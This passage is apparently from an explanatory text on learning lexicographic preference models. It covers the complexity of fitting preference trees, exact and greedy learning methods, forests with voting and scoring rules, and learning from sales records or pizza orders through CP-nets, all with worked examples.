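If some tree fits all the comparisons, finding one is usually easy. Booth and colleagues distinguish six classes of tree, counting those with known value orders separately, and their greedy method quickly finds a perfect tree in five of them. In the sixth, the order of attributes can vary, but each attribute keeps one order of values, which the program has to learn. A value order that suits one branch can then be wrong for another, as in the car example, and deciding whether a perfect tree exists is *NP-complete*. This means a computer can check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method of finding answers stays fast as the problem grows.

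When no tree fits all the comparisons, finding the one that gets the fewest wrong is NP-complete in all six classes. Schmitt and Martignon proved this for flat lists with known value orders, and Booth and colleagues extended the proof to the other classes. *Learning Partial Lexicographic Preference Trees over Combinatorial Domains* (Liu and Truszczynski, 2015) gives the complexity for trees that may leave attributes out.

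The sheer number of possible lists doesn't explain the difficulty. A pack of cards has far more orders than ten attributes do, and sorting one is easy. Schmitt and Martignon's proof instead turns a known hard puzzle into a set of comparisons. Imagine a museum that wants to post as few guards as possible at the junctions of its corridors, so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other. Give each junction its own attribute and add one extra attribute. A reference option has the good value for every junction and the bad value for the extra attribute. The comparisons are as follows:

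- For each junction, an option that is bad only on that junction's attribute beats the reference option.
- For each corridor, the reference option beats an option that is bad only on the attributes of the two junctions at its ends.

A list gets a corridor's comparison right only if it ranks one of the corridor's two junctions above the extra attribute. But each junction ranked above the extra attribute, which represents a guard, makes the list get that junction's own comparison wrong. Leaving a corridor unguarded also adds a mistake, so it never leads to fewer mistakes than placing a guard there. With three junctions in a row joined by two corridors, one guard in the middle is enough, and the best list gets four of the five comparisons right. A program that always found the best list quickly would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, for museums of any size.

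A consistent person could have made all the comparisons in this proof. The problem is hard because her ranking isn't lexicographic. Few people's preferences are exactly lexicographic, so a program will normally face the hard version of the problem.

Schmitt and Martignon also proved that no fast method is guaranteed to stay within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible number of mistakes, unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions. A share of right answers is easier to guarantee. If each attribute has two values, a program can put the attributes in any order, rank each attribute's values whichever way gets more comparisons right, and get at least half of them right. This guarantee is weak, because tossing a coin also gets half right on average.

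### Finding the best list anyway

These results concern what happens as the number of attributes grows. Many practical problems have ten or fewer, and for those a program may be able to find the best list exactly.

Liu and Truszczynski do this with *answer-set programming*. The programmer writes rules for what counts as a legal tree and adds the comparisons as facts, and a general-purpose solver searches for the legal tree that gets the most comparisons right. The running time grew exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the solver reached a two-minute limit on sets of only 250 comparisons.

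*Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* (Moussa and Liu, 2019) gives a faster way to learn flat lists. It uses *dynamic programming*, which solves small versions of a problem and reuses the answers in larger ones. After a list has used some set of attributes, the comparisons still undecided are those in which the two options agree on every attribute in the set, regardless of the order in which the list used them. The program therefore needs to store only the best score for each set. It finds that score by trying each attribute in the set as the last one and adding the number of remaining comparisons it decides correctly to the best score for the others.

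For the nine car choices, the calculation has seven steps:

| Attributes used | Best score | Order that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Body type | 4 | |
| Price | 3 | |
| Transmission | 2 | |
| Body type, price | 7 | body type first |
| Body type, transmission | 5 | either |
| Price, transmission | 4 | either |
| All three | 7 | body type first |

The last row shows that seven is the best score for any flat list. Going through subsets instead of orders saves little work with three attributes, but ten attributes have 3,628,800 orders and only 1,023 non-empty subsets. Moussa and Liu use the same idea to find the best order of values within each attribute. The running time is proportional to the number of comparisons, so a long record is not a problem. But the running time at least doubles with each added attribute, and thirty attributes would have about a billion subsets.

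They also tried a *genetic algorithm*, which imitates natural selection. The algorithm starts with 100 random lists and keeps the 50 that get the most comparisons right. It then makes two new lists from each of these, one by shuffling the order of attributes and one by shuffling the values of a single attribute. It repeats this for 100 generations.

Moussa and Liu compared the methods on random flat lists over ten attributes with five values each. They used each list to produce between a thousand and a million comparisons and reversed 15% of them to imitate mistakes. Each method learned from 80% of the comparisons and predicted the rest. Dynamic programming was the most accurate, the genetic algorithm came within one percentage point of it, and the greedy method was last. Dynamic programming was also faster than the genetic algorithm at every size. The greedy method was the fastest except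 on very large sets.

The test comparisons also contained reversals, so even the list that generated the data would have scored only about 85%. In a domain like this, the top three attributes decide more than 99% of random pairs, so a list can score within a point of the best one with the other seven attributes in entirely the wrong order. This makes the genetic algorithm's result less remarkable, even though it examined only around ten thousand of some 2 × 10^27 lists. Errors in the lower half of the list hardly affect predictions, but that half may be close to guesswork, which matters more to someone reading the list to learn what the person cares about.

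### Putting two attributes at one node

Bräuning and Hüllermeier's program, CLeRa, learns conditional trees that can group two attributes at one node, so a tree can represent a buyer who trades one off against the other. Larger groups are possible in principle, but a node that held every attribute could reproduce any ranking, so group size must be limited to keep the model from memorising the recorded comparisons.

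Trying every pair of attributes at every node would be slow. Ten attributes form 45 pairs, and the 16 combined values of two four-valued attributes can be ordered in about 20 trillion ways. CLeRa therefore first builds two provisional levels with one attribute per node, then considers only the attributes that appear there. When there are too many orders to try, Bräuning and Hüllermeier suggest ranking the combined values by how often each won minus how often it lost.

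They tested CLeRa on 15 public datasets made for *classification*, the task of predicting which class an item belongs to. These datasets contain no choices, so the researchers treated every item in a better class as preferred to every item in a worse one. They trained the program on nine-tenths of the items, had it rank the unseen tenth, and repeated this ten times. They measured the share of pairs from different classes that the model ordered correctly, counting a tie as half.

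Ten of the datasets had only two classes, which allowed a comparison with other methods. CLeRa did at least as well as an ordinary decision tree on all ten. It beat LexRank, an older program that learns flat lists, on six, and lost to it on the other four by less than 0.02 each. CLeRa's largest lead over LexRank was on radar signals from the ionosphere, where it scored 0.92 against 0.57. Bräuning and Hüllermeier think a standard lexicographic order was probably too restrictive for the datasets on which LexRank did badly.

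Liu and Truszczynski's results suggest that LexRank may instead have scored poorly because of how it chooses its list, and that some flat lists may fit the data quite well. Their greedy flat lists got 87% of pairs right on the ionosphere data and 74% on a German credit dataset where LexRank scored 0.45, which is worse than guessing. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, since Liu and Truszczynski used at most ten attributes and tested on items that had appeared in training.

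CLeRa did worse against naive Bayes, a standard statistical method, which beat it on seven of the ten datasets. The largest gap was on German credit, where naive Bayes scored 0.78 and CLeRa 0.63. Naive Bayes estimates how strongly each attribute value indicates the better class and in effect adds up the estimates, so it ranks items as an additive points model would. Conditions and grouped attributes did not make up for what the tree lost by ignoring everything below the deciding node.

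### Twelve datasets without a decision maker

Liu and Truszczynski's own 2016 experiments are still useful because they compare greedy and exact learning, and simple and complex trees, on the same data. Liu and Truszczynski also derived comparisons from class labels, using twelve datasets. For example, they treated benign tumours as preferred to malignant ones and edible mushrooms as preferred to poisonous ones. In two datasets the classes have no natural order, so they chose one arbitrarily. In one of these, a bus is preferred to an Opel, an Opel to a Saab, and a Saab to a van.

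They first trained flat lists on 250 pairs, using both exact and greedy methods. They then trained greedy lists and trees on 70% of the pairs in each dataset and tested them on the other 30%. The table gives the share of test pairs the models got right on six of the datasets. The general trees can vary the order of attributes and the order of values.

| Dataset | Exact list, 250 pairs | Greedy list, 250 pairs | Greedy list, 70% of pairs | Greedy general tree, 70% of pairs | Average nodes, list and tree |
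|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 84.8% | 83.6% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 6.0 and 109.5 |
| German credit | 72.2% | 72.2% | 74.3% | 75.7% | 9.7 and 190.0 |
| Ionosphere | 87.0% | 79.6% | 87.1% | 90.4% | 9.6 and 30.6 |
| Mushrooms | 84.8% | 70.3% | 71.6% | 76.6% | 7.6 and 16.3 |
| Nursery | 91.8% | 91.7% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 8.0 and 116.9 |
| Wine | 96.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 97.8% | 5.1 and 14.6 |

The greedy list came within two percentage points of the exact one on all of the twelve datasets except ionosphere and mushrooms. On mushrooms, the exact list learned from 250 pairs was 13 points better than a greedy list learned from 5,913, and 8 points better than a greedy tree of the most general kind. A designer who gets poor results from a greedy flat list should therefore try a better search before moving to a more complicated model. Moussa and Liu's dynamic programming now makes such a search practical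 for flat lists of this size.

More data improved accuracy only slightly. The greedy list for the car data gained 2.2 points when the training set grew from 250 pairs to 477,904, and the gain was 2.6 points or less on eleven of the twelve datasets. After a few hundred pairs, the flat list structure limits accuracy more than the amount of data does.

Conditional trees raised that limit a little, with the most general trees gaining between 0.1 and 5 points of accuracy over flat lists. On the car data, the gain was 0.2 points, while the model grew from 6 nodes to an average of 109.5. A person can memorise a list of six attributes but would have to look things up in a tree of over a hundred nodes. For cars and nursery applications, the flat list is clearly the better choice for anyone who wants to read the model. The choice is less clear for ionosphere, where the tree gained three points of accuracy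 but needed twenty more nodes.

Liu and Truszczynski favour trees that are built level by level, in which the order of attributes can vary but the order of values can't. These trees were usually within two points of the most general trees in accuracy and often much smaller, averaging 73 nodes on the car data and 50 on German credit. Liu and Truszczynski also learned forests of such trees, which were generally more accurate than single trees.

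Ordinary decision trees that Liu and Truszczynski trained to predict the winner of each pair were generally more accurate than LP-trees, though rarely by more than three percentage points. The apparent conflict with CLeRa's results may arise because Bräuning and Hüllermeier trained their decision trees to classify single items, then ranked the items by the estimated probability of the better class. *Voting-based ensemble learning for partial lexicographic preference forests over combinatorial domains* (Liu and Truszczynski, 2019) returned to the comparison with decision trees and found that it raised questions for further research.

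Liu and Truszczynski defend LP-trees on the grounds that a reader can see which attributes matter most and which option is best, and can gain insight into how the decision maker reasons. The first claim is fair, but these experiments don't support the second because they involved no decision maker. Nobody chose one mushroom over another in the mushroom data, so a tree learned from it describes which features go with edible mushrooms.

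The accuracy figures are also hard to apply to people. The comparisons were derived from class labels, so they lack the contradictions sometimes found in people's choices. The amount of data is also unrealistic, since a person making one choice every five seconds would need about 83 eight-hour days to make the 477,904 choices in the car training set. Liu and Truszczynski divided the data by pairs, so each car in the test had already appeared in about 550 training pairs on average. Predicting how a customer will judge next year's cars would be harder.

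### Learning from a few real choices

A person might make a hundred comparisons before losing patience. If the pairs are chosen at random and each attribute has four values, the most important attribute decides about 75 of them, the next about 19 and the third about five. That leaves one or two for all the attributes below. These comparisons may be enough to learn the top of a flat list, but they provide almost no information about the rest.

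A conditional tree has even less evidence for each branch. About 25 of the hundred comparisons tie on the top attribute, and these divide among four branches, so each branch has about six. If there are ten attributes, the program must then choose one of the remaining nine for each branch, and one of 24 possible orders of its values. Some combination will probably fit six comparisons well even if the person answered at random. The car buyer's sedan branch rested on only two choices. Her apparent taste for expensive sedans may be real, but two careless clicks would have produced the same tree. A designer could require a minimum number of comparisons before allowing a split, or ask her a few more questions about sedans.

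Most tests of learned lexicographic models on human choices come from consumer research. Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009), in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, compared a lexicographic model with an additive one estimated by conjoint analysis, the standard method in market research. They learned the lexicographic model with an exact algorithm that works through subsets much as Moussa and Liu's does. The model orders single values instead of whole attributes, so a traveller's list might put Spain first, then going by plane, then France. Overall, it predicted held-out answers less accurately than the additive model, but it was more accurate for a considerable minority of participants. It did better when people had ranked the products than when they had rated them.

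Yee and colleagues, who had developed that algorithm, got a more favourable result two years earlier. Their participants gave their preferences among 32 smartphones described by seven attributes, and the lexicographic model predicted held-out answers better than two additive methods. When they reanalysed ratings from another study, the lexicographic model did slightly worse than an additive one. Both groups found that lexicographic models suit rankings better than ratings. One plausible reason is that people who rank products can compare them side by side, one attribute at a time, while people who rate a single product have to judge it as a whole.

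Neither group tested trees with conditional importance like those Liu and Truszczynski learn. Liu and Truszczynski listed data from human subjects as future work in 2016. Bräuning, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2017), in *Lexicographic preferences for predictive modeling of human decision making*, came closer by applying a new learning algorithm for generalised lexicographic models to decisions in accounting. Correia, Cardoso and Palacios (2016), in *Learning and Ensembling Lexicographic Preference Trees with Multiple Kernels*, extended conditional trees to attributes that aren't categorical, so designers would not have to divide prices into bands.

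For now, an additive model is the safer default for predicting a new person's choices, particularly if the data are ratings. But the minority in Dieckmann and colleagues' study was large enough that a designer should also fit a flat list and keep whichever model better predicts that person's held-out choices. With ten attributes or fewer, fitting the list takes very little computation.

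## Combining many trees in a forest

Adding or removing a few comparisons can change a learned tree from the top down. The car buyer's flat list put body type first because body type correctly predicted four of her nine choices and price predicted three. If any two of choices 1 to 4 are missing from the record, body type predicts only two correctly and price still predicts three, so the greedy program puts price first. The new list ranks a cheap sedan above an expensive minivan, while the old one did the opposite, although the buyer's taste hasn't changed.

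Statisticians call such a model *unstable*. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) discusses this problem in health care, where a dataset often starts small and grows as patients are added. A physician has little reason to adopt a tree that changes with every update. The paper quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction. Breiman's remedy was the *random forest*, in which many trees vote, and researchers have tried the same with lexicographic trees.

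### Letting many trees vote

When the record is short, many lists fit it equally well, and a greedy program's pick among them is partly arbitrary. Yaman, Walsh and colleagues (2008) give an example in *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models* with five two-valued attributes. The better value of each attribute is known, and a list may leave attributes out. In the example, 31 lists contradict none of the three recorded comparisons. Given a new pair of options, 20 of these lists rank one option higher, 7 rank the other higher and 4 tie. A program that picked one of the 31 at random would go against the majority nearly a quarter of the time.

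In tests on simulated preferences over 15 attributes, with between 2 and 20 comparisons to learn from, voting was always more accurate than the average greedy list. It also protected against relying on a poor list. After two comparisons, the worst greedy list got only about 30% of new pairs right. But the simulated person always followed a lexicographic list exactly, so there was always a list that fitted every comparison.

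Liu and Truszczynski build forests for data that no tree fits perfectly. Their program works as follows:

1. Draw 50 comparisons at random from the training set, returning each one before drawing the next.
2. Learn one tree from those 50, with either the greedy or the exact method.
3. Repeat until there are 5,000 trees.
4. To compare two options, count how many trees prefer each. The option with more trees wins, and equal numbers make a tie.

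Step 4 is the *pairwise majority rule*. It helps because errors caused by chance in each small sample tend to cancel out. If each tree had a 60% chance of being right about some pair, independently of the others, a majority of 101 trees would be right about 98% of the time. But voting can't correct a mistake that most of the samples lead to. If each tree had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be wrong about 98% of the time.

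A forest can also represent trade-offs that no single tree can. Suppose three one-node trees prefer low price, long battery life and low weight respectively. A cheap, heavy laptop with a long battery life beats an expensive, light one with a short battery life by two votes to one. When two laptops differ on all three attributes, the majority always favours the one that is better on two. An LP-tree can't do this, because its top attribute alone decides all these pairs. Some of a forest's advantage may therefore come from this extra flexibility rather than from stability.

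### When the majority goes in a circle

Pairwise majority has a well-known defect. Suppose an attribute has three values, x, y and z, and a forest consists of three one-node trees:

- Tree 1: x > y > z
- Tree 2: y > z > x
- Tree 3: z > x > y

Trees 1 and 3 rank x above y, trees 1 and 2 rank y above z, and trees 2 and 3 rank z above x. Each value therefore loses to one of the others by two votes to one, so the forest has no best value, even though every tree has one. This is *Condorcet's paradox*. The forest's preferences form a circle, like those of the shopper who ignored small price differences.

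Two-valued attributes don't prevent it. Lang, Mengin and Xia, in *Aggregating Conditionally Lexicographic Preferences on Multi-Issue Domains*, give an example with three flat lists over two attributes, which can be retold as a dinner:

| List | Most important | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dish | fish-white > fish-red > meat-white > meat-red |
| 2 | Wine | meat-white > fish-white > meat-red > fish-red |
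| 3 | Wine | meat-red > fish-red > meat-white > fish-white |

The majority prefers meat-white to fish-white, fish-white to fish-red, and fish-red to meat-white. Meat-red loses to fish-white, so no option wins overall. This is possible only because the lists disagree about which attribute matters most. Lang and colleagues cite a proof that an odd number of trees over two-valued attributes always has an overall winner if all the trees share one order of importance. A program can find the winner by taking a majority vote on the most important attribute, then on the next, and so on.

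Liu and Truszczynski say they constructed their datasets in a way that prevents the paradox. Accuracy figures are a poor way to detect it, because each pair is scored separately. If the person's true order were x > y > z, the three-tree forest above would get two of the three pairs right but still couldn't recommend anything.

### Giving each option a score

Scoring rules avoid circles by giving every option a number and ranking the options by it. Under the *Borda* rule, each tree gives an option one point for every option ranked below it, and options that tie share their points equally. Under the *Copeland* rule, an option's score is the number of others it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. In the example with x, y and z, each value gets three Borda points and a Copeland score of zero, so both rules produce a three-way tie.

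Copeland ignores the size of a victory, while Borda takes account of how far apart each tree places two options. For flat lists over *n* two-valued attributes, Lang and colleagues give a simple formula for the Borda score: the better value of the attribute in position *r* is worth 2^(*n* − *r*) points. Here is a forest of three lists that all prefer cheap, light laptops with a long battery life:

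| Order of importance | Cheap | Long battery life | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, battery, weight | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Battery, price, weight | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Price, weight, battery | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 4 |

Borda scoring gives 10 points to a laptop whose only advantage is its low price and 11 to an expensive one with the other two advantages, so the expensive laptop ranks higher. Pairwise majority ranks the cheap one higher because two of the three lists put price first.

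The bottom row implies that a Borda forest of flat lists is an additive model, the kind that lexicographic trees were meant to replace. However many lists the forest contains, their points add up to a fixed number for each value of each attribute. This doesn't hold for conditional trees, in which the points for a value depend on the other attributes.

The recommendation also depends on which options the program includes in the scores. Suppose three trees rank laptops A > B > C and two rank them B > C > A. B gets seven Borda points, A six and C two. If C sells out and the shop recalculates, A gets three points and B two, so the recommendation changes from B to A even though no tree ranks C first. Scoring against the whole combinatorial domain avoids this. For Borda, that takes little computation, since a program can work out the size of each tied class in advance. For Copeland, with 1,000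 trees, scoring just one of the 1,048,576 options in the largest domain discussed so far would take about a billion comparisons.

Liu and Truszczynski (2018), in *Preference learning and optimization for partial lexicographic preference forests over combinatorial domains*, compared these rules on their twelve datasets. A single tree got 87% of test pairs right on average, and forests of 1,000 trees got from 89% with pairwise majority, the worst rule, to 91% with Borda, the best. The rules also produced similar rankings of the options, so a designer can choose among them mainly for convenience.

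Finding the best option is harder than comparing two. Under Borda, the best option is easy to find with flat lists, since the program picks the value with the most points for each attribute. With conditional preferences, finding it is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Liu and Truszczynski therefore used a simpler rule, under which each tree gives points only to the options in its top one, two or three classes. The problem is still NP-hard under this rule, but they translated it into a standard logic problem that has good solvers. The solver found the best option within 0.2 seconds for every forest they tried.

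They then checked these winners against 1,000 random options under the other rules, including Borda and Copeland. With large forests, the winners beat all or nearly all of the random options. That is good enough for most recommendations, but it doesn't prove that a winner is the best option. If a thousand options out of a million were better than the winner, it would still have more than a one in three chance of beating all 1,000 in a random sample.

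### How much accuracy a forest adds

The 2016 experiments used pairwise majority and 5,000 trees, each learned from 50 comparisons. Such small samples made exact learning feasible, because the solver could handle 50 comparisons but struggled with 250. The forest as a whole still drew on a much larger training set. The table shows the share of test pairs that flat lists and forests of flat lists ordered correctly on six of the datasets. The single greedy lists were learned from 70% of all pairs, and the single exact lists from 250 pairs.

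| Dataset | One greedy list | One exact list | Forest of greedy lists | Forest of exact lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 71.6% | 84.8% | 78.8% | 90.2% |
| Ionosphere | 87.1% | 87.0% | 83.0% | 92.5% |
| Cars | 85.8% | 84.8% | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| German credit | 74.3% | 72.2% | 75.4% | 77.9% |
| Nursery | 92.9% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Wine | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 96.9% |

On the mushroom data, a forest of exact lists was nearly 19 points better than one greedy list, but most of that gain came from exact learning rather than from using a forest. A single exact list, which a person can read, beat the forest of 5,000 greedy lists by six points.

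The greedy forest did worse than a single greedy list only on ionosphere. This is probably because ionosphere was the only dataset on which greedy lists improved markedly with more data, and each list in the forest had only 50 comparisons. If most of the small samples led to the same mistakes, voting would not have corrected them. The forest of exact lists did not have this problem and reached 92.5%.

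Across all twelve datasets, forests of exact lists averaged 89.5% accuracy and single exact lists 85.5%. The forest was more accurate on every dataset, by 0.9 to 6.7 points, although it also had more data to draw on. Forests of greedy trees with conditional importance and preferences averaged 89.3%, so on average they did no better than forests of exact lists. On the mushroom dataset, however, a forest of these greedy trees was much more accurate than a single one, at 91.8% compared with 76.6%.

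About 2,000 trees gave nearly the full gain, as one would expect from a vote among random samples. With 2,000 trees, the share that prefers one option is typically within about one percentage point of the share in a forest with infinitely many trees, so adding more can change the result only for pairs that are almost evenly split. Correia and colleagues also combined lexicographic trees, in what they call Rankdom Forests, and report results competitive with other lexicographic methods.

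Nobody knows whether a forest trained on one person's choices would show similar gains. If the person made 100 comparisons, a sample of 50 would contain about 40 different ones, and any two trees would share about 16. In the mushroom experiment, with 5,913 training pairs, two trees usually shared none. Trees trained on the same few choices will tend to repeat the same mistakes, which leaves less for voting to correct. But Yaman and colleagues found a clear benefit with 20 comparisons or fewer, though only for simulated people.

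### The price in readability

Nobody can read 5,000 lists, and reading a few doesn't help much, because the majority's ranking may match none of them. In the forest that ranked higher whichever laptop was better on two of three attributes, a reader who studied any one tree would mispredict some of the forest's results. Liu and Truszczynski suggest counting which attributes appear most often at the top of the trees. This gives a rough idea of what matters, but a reader can't use it to work out how two particular options compare.

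Even for a single pair, the trees that vote for the winner may have different reasons. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 trees prefer laptop A, 1,600 of them because of its price and 1,400 because of its battery life, while the other 2,000 prefer B because it is lighter. A wins, but more trees decided on weight than on either price or battery life. A program could report these numbers to the user, but they wouldn't give her a rule she could apply to the next pair.

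*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) responds to instability differently, arguing that if small changes in the data produce very different trees, there are probably many trees of nearly equal accuracy, and an expert can pick the one that is easiest to understand. The paper presents this as a strength of trees, while acknowledging that other researchers disagree. The argument is convincing when the trees make similar predictions, but weaker for the car buyer, whose two lists rank cheap sedans and expensive minivans in opposite orders. Picking the more readable list doesn't settle which she would rather have, so the program would do better to ask her. Even if she never sees the forest, the program can use it to choose a question, since the pairs on which its trees split most evenly are good candidates.

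A forest makes most sense for software that ranks many options without anyone needing to check the rule, such as a recommender sorting a large catalogue. There, getting four more pairs in a hundred right may be worthwhile. But when readability doesn't matter, other models can do better. In the 2018 experiments, an ordinary decision tree that predicted the winner of each pair got about 99% right, far more than any forest. Liu and Truszczynski attribute this to the large size of the decision trees, though the overlap between training and test items may also have helped. They argue for forests because a decision tree's predictions can form cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) and don't easily lead to a best option. That is a fair argument for a forest with a scoring rule, but not for one with pairwise majority, which can also produce cycles.

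Someone who wants to inspect or correct the model should start with a single exact list and move to a forest only if it predicts her held-out choices clearly better. If the forest consists of flat lists and uses Borda, the designer can print its total points for each value in a short table. It would then be worth fitting an additive model directly, to see whether the 5,000 lists were needed.

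## Learning from records of what was chosen

The learning programs described so far start from comparisons, which many businesses don't have. For example, a car maker whose website lets buyers choose the colour, roof and engine one at a time keeps a list of the cars it sold, but not of the cars each buyer turned down. With millions of combinations, no buyer could have considered them all.

Fargier, Gimenez and Mengin (2018) learn LP-trees from such lists in *Learning Lexicographic Preference Trees from Positive Examples*. They assume a hidden ranking of all the options, in which each option is at least as likely to sell as any option ranked below it. A buyer can still miss her favourite, for instance because it was out of stock or because there were too many options to take in. The program looks for the tree that ranks the options sold highest on average.

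### Ten sales

Suppose a dealer has sold ten cars, which vary only in colour and type of roof. Closed roofs outsold open ones by eight to two, and red outsold blue by six to four, so the program prefers closed roofs and red cars. It still has to decide which attribute comes first:

| Car | Sold | Rank with roof first | Rank with colour first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, closed | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue, closed | 3 | 2 | 3 |
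| Red, open | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Blue, open | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The mean rank of the ten sales is (5×1 + 3×2 + 1×3 + 1×4)/10 = 1.8 with the roof first and 2.0 with colour first, so the program puts the roof first.

A car drops two places if it has the less popular value of the first attribute, and one place if it has the less popular value of the second. Of the ten cars sold, two had open roofs and four were blue. Putting the roof first therefore gives a total drop of 2×2 + 4×1 = 8 places, while putting colour first gives 4×2 + 2×1 = 10. The attribute with the more lopsided counts should come first, because fewer cars then drop two places. Fargier and colleagues prove that, for any number of two-valued attributes, the flat list with the lowest mean rank orders them from the most lopsided counts to the least.

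They judge a learned tree by its *ranking loss*, which is how much lower the tree ranks an average sale than the hidden ranking does, as a share of all the options. Mistakes about popular options count for more than mistakes about rarely bought ones, which suits a program that makes recommendations. The loss can't be calculated because the hidden ranking is unknown. But the hidden ranking doesn't change, so the higher a tree ranks future sales on average, the smaller its loss. The mean rank the tree gives past sales is an estimate of the mean rank it will give future ones.

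### Building a tree with branches

For conditional trees, the program works from the top down, like the greedy programs that learn from pairs, but it counts sales. At each node it does the following:

1. It takes the sales that match the values on the branches above.
2. It orders the values of each unused attribute by how often they sold.
3. It compares attributes two at a time. For roof and colour, it counts the cars with the popular roof in the unpopular colour (three) and those with the popular colour and the unpopular roof (one). The roof wins. If attributes have more than two values, it compares averages.
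4. It makes a separate branch for each value only if enough sales would reach each branch. The threshold in the experiments was 20.

As in CLeRa, a node can also hold a small group of attributes, and the program ranks their combined values by sales. An optional last step removes branches that improve the mean rank too little to justify the extra nodes.

Fargier and colleagues prove that this method learns a tree that reproduces the hidden ranking exactly under three conditions: the ranking comes from an LP-tree of the permitted kind, the program always makes branches, and every option has sold strictly more often than every option ranked below it. The last condition requires every option to have a different number of sales, so with 1,024 options the record must contain at least 0 + 1 + … + 1,023 = 523,776 sales. No real record is likely to meet this condition, so experiments are needed to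 measure how well the method does with less data.

### Simulated sales and 27,088 Renaults

In the first experiment, the researchers generated random trees over ten attributes and used them to simulate sales, with higher-ranked options selling more often. They averaged the results over 750 trees for each sample size. The ranking loss was small and fell as the samples grew, except for flat lists, which stopped improving because most of the hidden trees had branches. Removing weak branches made the learned trees much smaller and more accurate, which suggests that the full trees had fitted chance patterns in the samples.

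The second experiment used 27,088 sales of one type of Renault, described by 48 mostly two-valued attributes. The program learned from nine-tenths of the sales and then acted as an adviser in simulated purchases of the rest. It went through the attributes in random order. For each one, it found the highest-ranked car that matched the values entered so far, recommended that car's value, and entered the value the buyer had chosen.

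The recommendation matched the buyer's value 78.2% of the time with a single tree and one attribute per node. The best result was 88.0%, with three attributes per node and three trees, each learned from a cluster of similar cars. Accuracy dropped with five clusters because each tree had fewer sales to learn from. Grouping attributes also reduced the model from about 2,300 nodes to about 90, although a node with three two-valued attributes contains a ranking of eight combinations.

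It is hard to tell how much of this accuracy comes from the trees. A flat list would recommend the best-selling value of each attribute, whatever the buyer had already picked, and Fargier and colleagues don't report how often that would have been right. If most buyers chose the same value for most of the 48 attributes, those shared choices could explain much of the 78%.

The mean ranks are also less impressive than they look. The best set of trees placed the average sale within the top 0.0000007% of options, while a random tree would place it halfway down. But 48 two-valued attributes allow about 280 trillion combinations, so the average sale would still rank around two millionth. This figure uses each car's best rank among the three trees.

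### How much computing, and how many sales

Finding the best flat list is NP-complete when the data are inconsistent comparisons, but it is much easier when the data are sales. An attribute's sales counts are the same wherever it stands in the list, so a program can score each attribute separately and sort them by score. *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) proves that this takes polynomial time. Because the scores use only the total sales of each value, a flat list can't reflect which values buyers like to combine.

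If nodes can hold several attributes, the best list depends on how they are grouped, so the 2022 paper's algorithm tries every grouping. There are 9,496 ways to divide ten attributes into singles and pairs, and nearly 24 billion ways to divide twenty. For trees with branches, Fargier and colleagues conjecture that finding the one with the lowest mean rank is NP-hard.

They also give an upper bound on the number of sales needed, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. For 95% confidence that a flat list over two-valued attributes has a ranking loss of at most 0.1, their formula gives about 11,000 sales for ten attributes and under 14,000 for 48. These figures are conservative, and a direct calculation for ten attributes gives about 1,200. The bound also grows with the square of the number of branches, so it is a hundred times larger for a tree with ten branches than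 for a flat list.

### CP-nets from constrained choices

Selections can also be used to fill in the tables of a CP-net, especially if the record includes what the person was free to choose. Siler (2017), in *Learning Conditional Preference Networks from Optimal Choices*, gives the example of a customer who can order any combination of pizza toppings that are in stock. Each record contains the pizza she ordered and the attributes that circumstances had already fixed, such as "no pepperoni today". Siler assumes that she ordered the best pizza available to her, so with ten toppings in stock, one order is equivalent to 1,023 comparisons, one with each other possible pizza.

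Suppose she orders pepperoni and peppers when everything is in stock, and only mushrooms when there is no pepperoni. The program adds one topping at a time to the network, trying the smallest sets of parents first. Pepperoni was available only for the first order, and she took it, so it needs no parents. Peppers need a parent because she took them once and refused them once. Making pepperoni the parent resolves the conflict, because she wants peppers with pepperoni and not without it. Mushrooms need a parent too, but either pepperoni or peppers would work, and the two orders aren't enough to tell which is right.

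A CP-net fits an order if that order is the network's only best option under the recorded conditions. If a CP-net without cycles fits all the orders and stays within a set number of parents, the program finds one in polynomial time. If the customer ever orders two different pizzas under the same conditions, perhaps for variety, no such network fits and the program returns nothing.

Siler tested the program on 100 simulated customers with ten two-valued attributes, giving it between 5 and 80 orders from each. On the smallest sets, the learned networks reproduced fewer of the customer's preferences than a random CP-net did. With many orders under varied and tight restrictions, they came close to the true networks. Large sets of orders with few restrictions were much less useful, because a consistent customer with a free choice orders the same pizza every time. Stock shortages can therefore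 make a shop's records more informative, provided the shop records the shortages too.

### Choices that are only usually the best

Laing (2020), in *Conditional Preference Networks*, assumes that a person picks better options more often, but not that every choice is the best one available. She scores each possible CP-net by how well it agrees with the number of times each option was chosen. A table's score is the probability, given the record, that every row ranks the more frequently chosen value first. The network's score is the product of its tables' scores.

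The ten car sales show how this works if we assume that one person made all ten choices. Closed roofs lead by eight to two, so the probability that she tends to choose them more often is about 0.98. For red over blue, at six to four, it is about 0.75. A network without arrows therefore scores about 0.73. Adding an arrow from roof to colour splits the colour table into two rows. Red leads by five to three among closed cars, which gives 0.77, and ties with blue among open cars, which gives 0.5. The colour table now scores only 0.39, so the program leaves the arrow out. Extra rows lower the score unless the records support them strongly enough, which helps keep the model from fitting chance patterns.

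The program repeatedly adds or removes whichever arrow improves the score most, and stops when no change improves it enough. Laing tested it on simulated people, each making up to 1,000 choices among options with five or ten attributes. She reports that the learned models agreed closely with the people's true preferences and with choices not used in the learning.

### A network for a group of buyers

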